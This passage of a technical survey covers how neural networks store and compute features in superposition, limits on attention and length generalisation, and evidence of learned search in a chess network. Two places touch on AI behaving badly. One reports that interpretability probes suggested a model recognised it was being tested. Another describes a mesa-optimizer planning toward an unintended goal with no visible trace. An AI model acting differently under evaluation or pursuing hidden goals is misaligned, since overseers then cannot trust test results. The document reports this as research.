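Training may also leave some of a network's capacity unused. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), all features are equally important, but a network can do best by storing some in overlapping directions and dropping others, depending on its width and the data.

### Computing pairwise ANDs with shared neurons

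A network must combine stored features to use them. A standard test is to compute the AND of every pair of m features. One ReLU neuron can do this for a single pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both features are active. But a million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, let the pairs share neurons. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The average output of all neurons connected to both members of a pair then approximates their AND. For example, take 10,000 neurons, each connected to each feature with a probability of 5 per cent. About 25 of them are connected to any given pair. If three features are active in total, the expected average is:

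- 1.05 if both members of the pair are active
- 0.10 if one member is active
- 0.01 if neither is

A threshold of 1/2 separates these cases. By chance, some pairs share fewer neurons or have more interference, so the proof uses more neurons as m grows. If the input features are not themselves in superposition, the number needed grows only as a power of log m. The proof uses the eighth power, so this growth rate describes very large m better than realistic sizes. For a million features, (ln m)⁸ is already 1.3 billion, although that is still far below the number of pairs.

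A network needs more width when its inputs are in superposition. The paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) for a single layer, while its detailed theorem gives about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors would also grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that reduce the interference. With these layers, a network of width d can emulate sparse circuits of width about d^1.5 and any polynomial depth.

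They also proved that one can read all pairwise ANDs off a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. Finding a feature in a network's vectors therefore does not show that the network uses it.

Reading ANDs directly from a stored vector takes little width if each AND has its own output unit. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated the vector width at which a single threshold layer starts to get all pairwise ANDs right. For a million features with ten active, the leading terms of their formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600, depending on where the thresholds lie and on whether the expected number of errors must approach zero or only the chance of any error. But the layer would need half a trillion output units, one for each pair. This reduces the vector's width without reducing the number of neurons.

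### A counting bound on neurons and parameters

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. In their task, the network computes the AND of each pair in a list of m′ pairs of inputs and outputs the results in order. The same design must work for any such list, given suitable parameters. Two different lists require different outputs on some input, so they need different parameters. The parameters must therefore contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify the list.

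A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so each entry in the list takes about 38.9 bits. A million ANDs take 38.9 million bits, or 2.4 million 16-bit parameters. If these form a single square matrix, the network needs at least 1,559 neurons. Storage differs because one fixed set of directions serves for every task. With overlaps of at most 0.2, a threshold of 1/2 can always identify two active features, and by the formula above, a width of (4 ln m)/0.04 is sufficient.

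| Features, and ANDs to compute | Width sufficient to store the features | Width necessary to compute the ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,382 | 1,559 |
| 1 billion | 2,072 | about 60,600 |
| 1 trillion | 2,763 | about 2.2 million |

At a million features, the widths needed for storage and computation are nearly the same. Beyond that, the width for storage grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the width for computation grows roughly with the square root of that number. Spreading the parameters over ten matrices would lower the values in the right-hand column by a factor of about three. The bound has the same form if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, provided that share is below one half.

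Hänni and colleagues' network is consistent with this bound despite having few neurons. It always computes every AND, so its weights do not need to specify which ones to compute. Only the vectors that read off the results depend on which ANDs are used.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach their bound, with about √m′ log m′ neurons, a constant number of layers and no errors. For a trillion ANDs, this is about 28 million neurons, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The main part of the construction assigns each output its own random set of neurons and routes both inputs to that set. Each neuron adds what it receives, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The network then averages over each set, which reduces the interference from overlapping sets, and a threshold removes the rest. Features that occur in very many outputs would cause too much overlap, so the network handles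 them separately.

Hänni and colleagues' construction, by contrast, assigns the random sets to the inputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's greater capacity, nearly d² features compared with d^1.5, to their use of a threshold after every stage. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the difference between exact and approximate readout does not by itself explain why published bounds differ. The required width also depends on how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are and whether the layers must work in sequence.

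All these results assume that very few features are active at once. In Adler and Shavit's construction, allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten active features, v·2ᵛ alone is 10,240. Real models probably have more than ten active features, and many may take a range of values instead of only 0 and 1.

There is some evidence that training can produce such circuits. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found their output-based sets of neurons in small networks trained by gradient descent. An earlier toy model of computation in superposition turned out not to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva (2026) probably did achieve it by training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors heavily. The network had to apply ReLU to each of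 its sparse inputs, and it learned a sparse code resembling those theorists had proposed.

### What two halves of an input can exchange

Width also limits how much information attention can move between positions. The induction head argument, in which Alice sends Bob a message, applies to any task where one half of the input must supply many bits to the other. In a single layer, the number of bits the two halves can exchange is roughly the number of heads times the head dimension times the bits of precision per number.

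Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, used this to contrast two similar tasks. In pair matching, the input is a list of N whole numbers, and the network must decide for each whether some number in the list brings the sum to zero modulo M. One attention head with three numbers per key is enough. It places each number x on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, at the angle 2πx/M. The queries and keys are chosen so that the score of x and y is cos(2π(x + y)/M), which reaches 1 only if x + y is a multiple of M. A blank token always scores 1 as well. With M = 12 and the list 3, 5, 7, 10, the scores for two of the numbers are:

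| Query | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |

Multiplying the attention scores by a large constant makes the 5 attend equally to the 7 and the blank, and the 3 attend almost only to the blank. The value is 1 at every number and 0 at the blank, so the head outputs about 1/2 for the 5 and about 0 for the 3. The feed-forward network maps these outputs to yes and no, respectively.

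In triple matching, the network must decide for each number whether it and two others add up to zero modulo M. A single layer cannot do this unless its heads, width or precision grow with the list. To prove it, Sanford and colleagues start from a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of n bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. This is known to require n bits of communication. The first number in the network's input is 0. Alice writes i if her bit in place i is 1, Bob writes M − i if his is, and both write 1 otherwise. With M = 20 and places 2 to 5:

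| Place | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit and number | 0 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 5 |
| Bob's bit and number | 1 → 18 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 15 |

The 0 belongs to a matching triple, 0 + 5 + 15, because both lists have a 1 in place 5. So a layer that solved triple matching would also solve the two-list problem, and Alice and Bob could run it by exchanging only their partial sums for each head. As with the induction head, this argument rules out a layer of realistic size only on very long inputs.

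Sanford and colleagues conjecture, with only a heuristic argument, that using several layers does not help unless their number or size grows as a power of N. A layer that scored triples of positions would need just five numbers per key, but for 1,000 numbers it would compute a billion scores instead of a million. Sanford and colleagues also point out that language rarely requires matching triples without hints. For example, if two members of the triple are adjacent, two ordinary layers suffice, one to add neighbours and one to match pairs.

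Width also determines how many positions a head can select. To average the values at q arbitrary positions, a head needs keys whose number of entries grows roughly in proportion to q and only logarithmically with N. A recurrent network that computes these averages needs at least about N bits of state.

### Measured storage

The counting bound concerns how many bits the parameters must contain. Several groups have measured how many bits of training data they do contain, with different results:

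| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | Synthetic facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues (2025) | Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), with each fact appearing about 1,000 times. The models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, counting only knowledge they could use to answer questions. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits did not change this result. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters stores 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

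Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The training sequences were uniformly random, so the models had no patterns to learn and could predict better than chance only by memorising. As the data set grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and a different family of small transformers. It gives two estimates, a lower one from a line fitted to six model sizes and a higher one from a line forced through zero.

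The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reproducing a random sequence is easier than retrieving a fact in answer to a new question, which may explain why Morris and colleagues' figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's. The random-label models also had to connect each label to the right input. Training length and model design differ as well, so none of these figures is a fixed property of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless uses a range of 2 to 4 bits to relate model size to factual knowledge, and estimates the undisclosed sizes of some models from their factual knowledge.

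All three figures are far below the 16 bits often used to store a parameter. These experiments did not test whether a network could store the wiring of a circuit as densely as facts. If it could, 14 billion bits would specify about 360 million pairwise ANDs among a million features.

### A workspace of words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined which of a model's many features take part in its unwritten reasoning. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and that a small selection of their results enters a shared workspace from which many other processes can draw. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the drafts with Anthropic. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious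 global workspace?* (2026) that the study changed partly in response to their queries.

Gurnee and colleagues refined the logit lens, the method that Brauer and colleagues had used to examine filler dots. It assumes that all layers encode information in the same way. Their Jacobian lens first translates the vector h from layer ℓ with a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

which describes how a small change at position t affects the last layer at that position and all later positions t′. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that the matrix captures what a vector generally disposes the model to say and not its use in one text. Applying the model's final output step to J_ℓ h gives a ranked list of words.

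When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens found "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes found "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The vocabulary contains more words than the vector has dimensions, so the directions that the lens assigns to words are themselves in superposition. Only a relatively small number were strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the vectors that can be built from a few of these directions. In a band of middle layers, the J-space resembles a workspace. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into the next word. Within the band, the model's weights read from and write to these directions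 more broadly than to others. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

This experiment is good evidence that such reasoning depends on a small part of what the model represents, but much weaker evidence of a limit on capacity. The size of the J-space depends on how many directions one allows at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call this number somewhat arbitrary and varied it in their analyses. A trained model may also keep few words active because it needs no more, even if its width would allow more. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a short list of words does not rule out other intermediate results in directions the lens misses.

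## What training finds among the functions a network can express

### Three gates that are hard to train

Finding weights from examples can be hard even for a tiny network. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three threshold gates, in which two hidden gates each receive all n inputs and an output gate computes the AND of their results. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights reproduce every label in a given list of labelled examples. A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield polynomial-time methods for a large family of other problems, and no such method is known for any of them.

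The proof translates a colouring puzzle into training examples. The puzzle consists of some objects and some groups of these objects. Each object must be red or blue, and no group may have only one colour. With three objects and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one can colour object 2 blue and the others red. In the training examples, each input bit stands for an object. The empty input and every group get the label 1, and every single object gets the label 0. The colouring then provides the weights, and each hidden gate fires if its sum is at least −1/2:

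| Input | Label | First gate: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Second gate: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Do both fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 3 | no |
| 010 | 0 | 3 | −1 | no |
| 001 | 0 | −1 | 3 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |

Conversely, any weights that fit the examples solve the puzzle. Both gates must fire on the empty input, so their thresholds are zero or negative. If a gate rejects two objects separately, both weights lie below its threshold, and so does their sum, so the gate also rejects the two together. A group with the label 1 must therefore contain objects that different gates reject, and colouring the objects by gate solves the puzzle. If {1, 3} were also a group, no colouring would exist, so no weights would fit.

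Blum and Rivest's theorem is a worst-case result for networks with a fixed number of gates. A network with one hidden gate for each example labelled 1 could easily fit the same list. Practitioners usually train networks with far more units than the task requires, so the theorem does not explain why such networks fail on particular functions.

### Parity and sharp minima

Transformers often fail on parity in practice. David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer for it by hand in 2022, but they could not find such a solution by training. They also noticed that a small change to one of the hand-built transformer's weights greatly increased the error. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable.

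The argument uses average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function of n bits, this is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 101, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it is about 8, because a single flip can change the answer only when the counts of 0s and 1s differ by one. For the function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

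Hahn had shown in 2020 that one flipped bit usually changes the vectors elsewhere by only about 1/n. To turn this into a different answer, the network needs large weights or strong magnification by layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin proved the trade-off

C · (average of B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads, C grows with the size of the weights, and B is the combined magnification by layer normalisation. For parity, s = n, and the right-hand side grows nearly as fast as √n. For majority, s grows only as √n, so longer strings do not require more magnification on average.

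Strong magnification requires a vector whose entries are almost equal, so a small random change to the weights usually destroys it by spreading the entries out. Hahn and Rofin's second theorem covers transformers whose width is more than 12 times the number of layers. It shows that if such a transformer computes parity, a tiny random change to its weights changes its output on sufficiently long strings by a mean square of nearly 1. For comparison, when the two answers are 1 and −1, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1. A transformer that computes parity is therefore at a sharp minimum, where the error is low but rises steeply in almost every direction.

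The hand-written parity program for attention is fragile too. Its attention scores peak at the position whose number equals the count c of 1s. If the weight that produces the key 2j is 1% too large, the peak moves to 1.01c. When c is 40, the peak is at 40.4, so the network reads position 40 and gives the right parity. When c is 60, the peak is at 60.6, so the network reads position 61 and gives the wrong parity. The error doesn't change the output on short strings, so training on them does little to correct it.

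Hahn and Rofin trained transformer encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Among the runs that learned their task, sharpness increased steadily with string length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the error fell to zero exactly when sharpness shot up.

They also tested which functions transformers prefer when more than one fits the training data. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, with labels from a random function. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the original, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when the labels came from these learned functions than when they came from the random ones.

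The theorems describe the error surface around a solution, not the path training takes. They also cover only encoders, in the limit of very long strings. They therefore explain well why a learned parity solution fails on longer strings, but less well why some transformers cannot learn eight-bit parity at all.

### Predicting success from short programs

Sensitivity does not explain why transformers also have trouble copying strings with repeated symbols, since each output symbol depends on only one input symbol. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes that transformers tend to learn the shortest program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, that fits the training data. If this program is correct at every length, the transformer should generalise to longer inputs. The conjecture has three conditions: one transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the program must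 be short, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths.

RASP-L uses small whole numbers and limits what a program can do with positions. It can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do arithmetic with them. This excludes the RASP program for parity, which computes `indices % 2`. The researchers trained transformers from scratch and tested them on longer inputs:

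| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | 50 | nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | yes | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Copy a string of two symbols | none found | various | fails |
| Add decimal numbers | none found | various | no better than chance with five more tokens |
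| Parity | none found | various | no better than chance with five more tokens |
| Add numbers with reversed digits and position labels | yes | more than 40 | most runs perfect at 50 |
| Parity with written steps and position labels | yes | 40 | all runs perfect at 50 |

The last two tasks are good evidence for the conjecture, because the models generalised once the researchers changed the format to allow a short program. Written steps can also reduce accuracy on longer inputs, as they did in the task of finding the most frequent symbol, where the researchers used a format that seems natural to people but requires a longer program.

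The program view also predicted how a transformer would handle inputs missing from its training data. In one experiment, a transformer learned the AND of 20 bits from examples in which the last five bits were always 1. Ignoring those five bits would also have fit these examples, but the transformer gave the right answer every time when one of them was 0. Searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, and leaving out the last five positions would make the program longer.

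*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a task is easy to learn if a short program solves it. It argues that a small transformer might find a short program by chance, whereas a large one with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically until one starts to reduce the error. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that no RASP-L program exists for a task.

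### Counting programs and a theorem about length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with C-RASP, the language based on counting. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, adds, subtracts and compares such counts, and combines the results with Boolean logic. An extended version can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns such as "every second position". The following program checks whether a string contains *ab*:

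```
after_a(i) = (number of a's at position i − 1) ≥ 1
ab(i)      = symbol i is b, and after_a(i)
answer(i)  = (number of positions j ≤ i where ab(j) holds) ≥ 1
```

They proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with such a program. For each n, the learner considers transformers with a context of n tokens that are correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, where simplicity means few layers and heads, low precision, small weights, and little attention that depends only on the distance between two positions. If n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

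The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. If one simple algorithm solves the task at every length, the learner never needs a more complicated one. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple, and every wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all the wrong ones, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not give the required length. It also assumes that the learner sees every short input and finds a near-optimal solution, and gradient descent may not find one.

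For some tasks, no algorithm of this kind exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues showed that only about log N bits can pass from the first half of a 2N-symbol input to the second, because attention can use position only locally or in a repeating pattern. But copying an arbitrary string requires N bits. Addition is at least as hard, since adding zero to a number copies it.

In their experiments, transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of 101 to 150. The results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the predictions. Among 17 regular languages, the transformers generalised on only the 13 that have a C-RASP program. Some of these predictions are not obvious. Transformers can learn to tell whether a string of only a's has even length, but given a string of a's, b's and blanks, they fail to tell whether the last non-blank symbol is a b, which an automaton can do with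 one bit of memory.

Circuit complexity predicts these results poorly. All the tasks are in TC0, but transformers fail to generalise on copying and addition, which are also in the smaller class AC0, and succeed on majority, which is outside AC0. The experiments give the theory favourable conditions, because the researchers chose model sizes and learning rates by accuracy on inputs of 51 to 100 symbols and so measured what a well-chosen setting can achieve.

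### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer that gets every training input right may not have learned the automaton's step-by-step rule. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. The merging method is a shortcut because its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The paper also proves that many automata have shortcuts of constant depth.

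Suppose a piece moves around a ring of three places. The instruction F moves it one place in its current direction, and R reverses that direction. For F F R F R F, the network's first layer counts the R's before each F, which gives 0, 0, 1 and 2. The piece moves forwards if the count is even and backwards if it is odd. The second layer adds the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the piece ends two places forwards from its start. Two layers are enough for any number of instructions if the network can take remainders of large counts.

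Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in the 1960s that every automaton can be broken down into simple components. When the components are only memory cells and counters like the two in this example, the number of layers depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input. Permutations of five objects contain a component that does not reduce to counters, so this construction does not cover them.

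Standard training found shallow but brittle solutions for a wide range of automata. Transformers that had learned parity on strings with equally many 0s and 1s on average became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and failed on longer strings. Both failures would be expected if attention counts the 1s and the feed-forward network has learned which counts are odd. The number of 1s is between 35 and 65 in about 99.8 per cent of random 100-bit strings, so training provides almost no examples of other counts. A recurrent network that flips one bit at every 1 does not have this problem.

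### Learning with written steps

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier to learn as well as to express. If a transformer writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends on only two earlier ones, the last parity and the next bit. Flipping any other bit has no effect on the new token if the written text stays the same. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for every finite automaton. In their experiments, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

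For permutations, Huang, Wen and colleagues proved how far the learned steps carry over to longer problems. Their one-layer transformer receives a list of instructions that link variables, such as b = g(a), and writes the variables' values one after another. At each step, attention must find the last value written and the instruction that uses it. How sharply it learns to focus on these two depends on the instructions:

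- If exactly one instruction leads from any state to any other, as with rotations of a ring, the focus is sharp. After training on short problems of fixed length, the transformer can solve problems whose length grows as a power of d, the maximum length in this set-up.
- If the state is the place of one object among five, 24 of the 120 permutations lead from any place to any other. These act as distractors, and the transformer generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

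Training a transformer on its own output removes the second limit. In each round, the transformer solves the longest problems it can and trains on those solutions, and it can then solve problems twice as long. About log d rounds are enough to reach length d. The proof covers a very small transformer and artificial problems, but it shows that gradient descent can learn a task that is probably outside TC0.

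*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit on this kind of success. If a C-RASP program can generate all the written steps and the answer using a fixed set of symbols, the problem is in TC0. Written steps let a transformer express every problem in P, but for problems outside TC0 the idealised learner is not guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs. For some ratio of test length to training length, it keeps failing however long the training inputs become. Huang, Wen and colleagues' proof avoids this limit because the number of variable names grows with the problem's length.

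Kraus and colleagues used the same workaround to simulate any Turing machine. Each cell of the tape gets its own label, called a signpost, so the transformer can find a cell by matching symbols instead of computing positions. It must still determine the cell's latest value. Counting programs cannot in general find the most recent of several entries, so the written steps record changes instead of values. If a cell that started at 0 has the entries "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now contains 1. The transformer can count these changes without knowing their order. The text's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. In the earlier construction of Jiang and colleagues, it depends on the running time of a counter machine, which may be longer.

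They tested these formats on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. On parity, models that recorded changes generalised to twice the training length, while those that used ordinary written steps failed. For permutations of five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes helped further. These figures come from the three best runs for each format, selected partly by their performance on longer inputs. Signposts in prompts also generally helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on longer permutation and Boolean problems.

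A real model's vocabulary is finite, but so is its context, and a context of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. It is harder to decide what to label and which changes to record in a problem that does not resemble a Turing machine.

### What a failed training run establishes

A network may be able to learn a function even if one training run fails. The small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues failed at parity on eight bits, but networks learned it on 25 bits in 39 of Hahn and Rofin's runs. In Huang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, some four-layer transformers with position vectors fitted parity perfectly on strings of up to 50 bits but failed on longer ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* suggests that an ordinary transformer could learn parity if it mostly ignores position vectors, because its first layer then roughly averages the bits, which gives the share of 1s.

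Changing the training data can be enough to make a network learn a function that it can express but otherwise fails to learn. In ordinary addition problems with random digits, long chains of carries are rare. When the RASP-L experiments made carry chains of every length equally common, transformers given position labels learned to add numbers longer than those in training, with the digits in the usual order. Additional feedback can have the same effect. London and Kanade's filler tokens helped with parity only when the tokens had intermediate targets.

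Changing the architecture also helps with length generalisation. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains a transformer that loops a number of times depending on the problem and gets feedback only on its final answer. The looped model generalised better than the baselines on copying, parity and addition, the three tasks for which nobody had found a short RASP-L program. The negative predictions of RASP-L and C-RASP therefore apply to ordinary transformers that answer in one pass after standard training. A larger model trained on other data, or a looped one, may succeed on the same task.

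## Whether networks contain search and planning, 2019 to 2026

Training searches through possible weights for ones that give a low error. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that the resulting network could also search, for example through possible plans for one with a good predicted outcome. They called a network a mesa-optimizer if it represents an objective internally and searches for options that score highly on it. Useful behaviour alone doesn't meet this definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search.

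Learned search matters for safety because the programmers do not specify its objective. An agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would plan competently towards the wrong goal. If it planned within a single forward pass, no written text would show the plan.

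Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training would produce a search instead of a set of fixed responses. They measured optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Enabling the network to do x bits of searching when it runs costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest is spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

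(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. If f(x) = x², for example, and P is large enough, the best x is N/2, so more varied environments favour more searching at run time. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also expected memory and recurrence to favour learned search, because these give a network more time to compute, and expected penalties on running time to work against it. They even conjectured, speculatively, that a circuit of minimal size or minimal depth for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

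### The parts of a search

A search combines several operations, each of which a network could supply in more than one way:

| Requirement | Purpose | Possible form in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions | Keep several options open | Separate positions, or separate directions in a vector |
| Model of outcomes | Predict what follows an action | Tables in the feed-forward network, or attention that follows the rules of movement |
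| Evaluation | Score the predicted outcomes | Weighted sums |
| Comparison | Select the best score | Threshold gates, or attention |
| Memory or repetition | Look several actions ahead | More layers, recurrent updates, loops or written text |

The last requirement takes the most computation. With 30 possible moves at every turn, there are 27,000 sequences of three moves and 729 million of six. A network can examine them in parallel, which takes width, or one after another, which takes serial steps. It can save work by discarding poor moves early or by merging sequences that lead to the same position.

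### How hard planning is

The standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each possible next state, and the rewards. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for such a process is P-complete.

Planning perfectly in some games is at least as hard as evaluating a circuit of AND and OR gates, because the circuit can itself be turned into a game. The player starts at the output gate and moves backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate the player chooses which incoming wire to follow, and at an AND gate a coin toss decides. The player wins by reaching an input of 1. Since the coin can fall either way, the player can be certain of winning only if the circuit outputs 1. Unless TC0 equals P, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot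 evaluate circuits of every size in a single pass, so it cannot plan perfectly in all of these games either.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel machines can solve the problem quickly without the coin toss, when each action has only one possible outcome. One method finds the best reward for getting from any state to any other in two steps, then four, then eight, much as looped transformers find paths in a graph.

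All this assumes that the input lists every state, but a puzzle gives only a starting position and rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than P. If so, even a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens cannot solve every level.

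These theorems concern perfect solutions to every instance of every size, so they don't rule out many kinds of planning. Looking ahead a fixed number of steps takes a fixed number of layers, given enough width. A network can also estimate the value of every state by repeatedly updating each value from those of the states that may follow. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total, so 44 rounds of updates give an estimate of that accuracy, however many states there are. In the circuit game, the reward for a deep circuit comes so late that it would barely affect such an estimate.

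Training can also do much of the computation in advance and store the results as patterns. The complexity class implies nothing about boards of a fixed size, because they have a finite number of arrangements. A Sokoban level with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area, for example, has at most about 38 million.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search to play chess well. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer that plays chess without external search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues describe its level as arguably approaching a grandmaster's in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They examined the internals of a similar network, because one cannot tell from playing strength alone whether such a network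 looks ahead internally.

The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a program that searches through moves. The study used the network alone, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its rating on the chess site Lichess exceeds 2,600. Each of the 64 squares has its own vector, and attention can move information between any two squares. The network was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, from which it could have learned patterns, a method for looking ahead, or a mixture of the two.

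The study used 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, which comes two turns later, counting each player's turn separately.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network uses information about that third move. They made a small change to the position, chosen to alter Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the vector of a single square in one layer with the vector from the changed position. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability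 of 50 per cent to 13. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37.

Attention heads seem to carry this information to the first move. One head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from reading that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of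 cases. These heads seem to supply part of a model of outcomes.

A probe is a simple formula trained to read information from a network's vectors. A probe trained to predict the third move was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on an untrained copy of the network.

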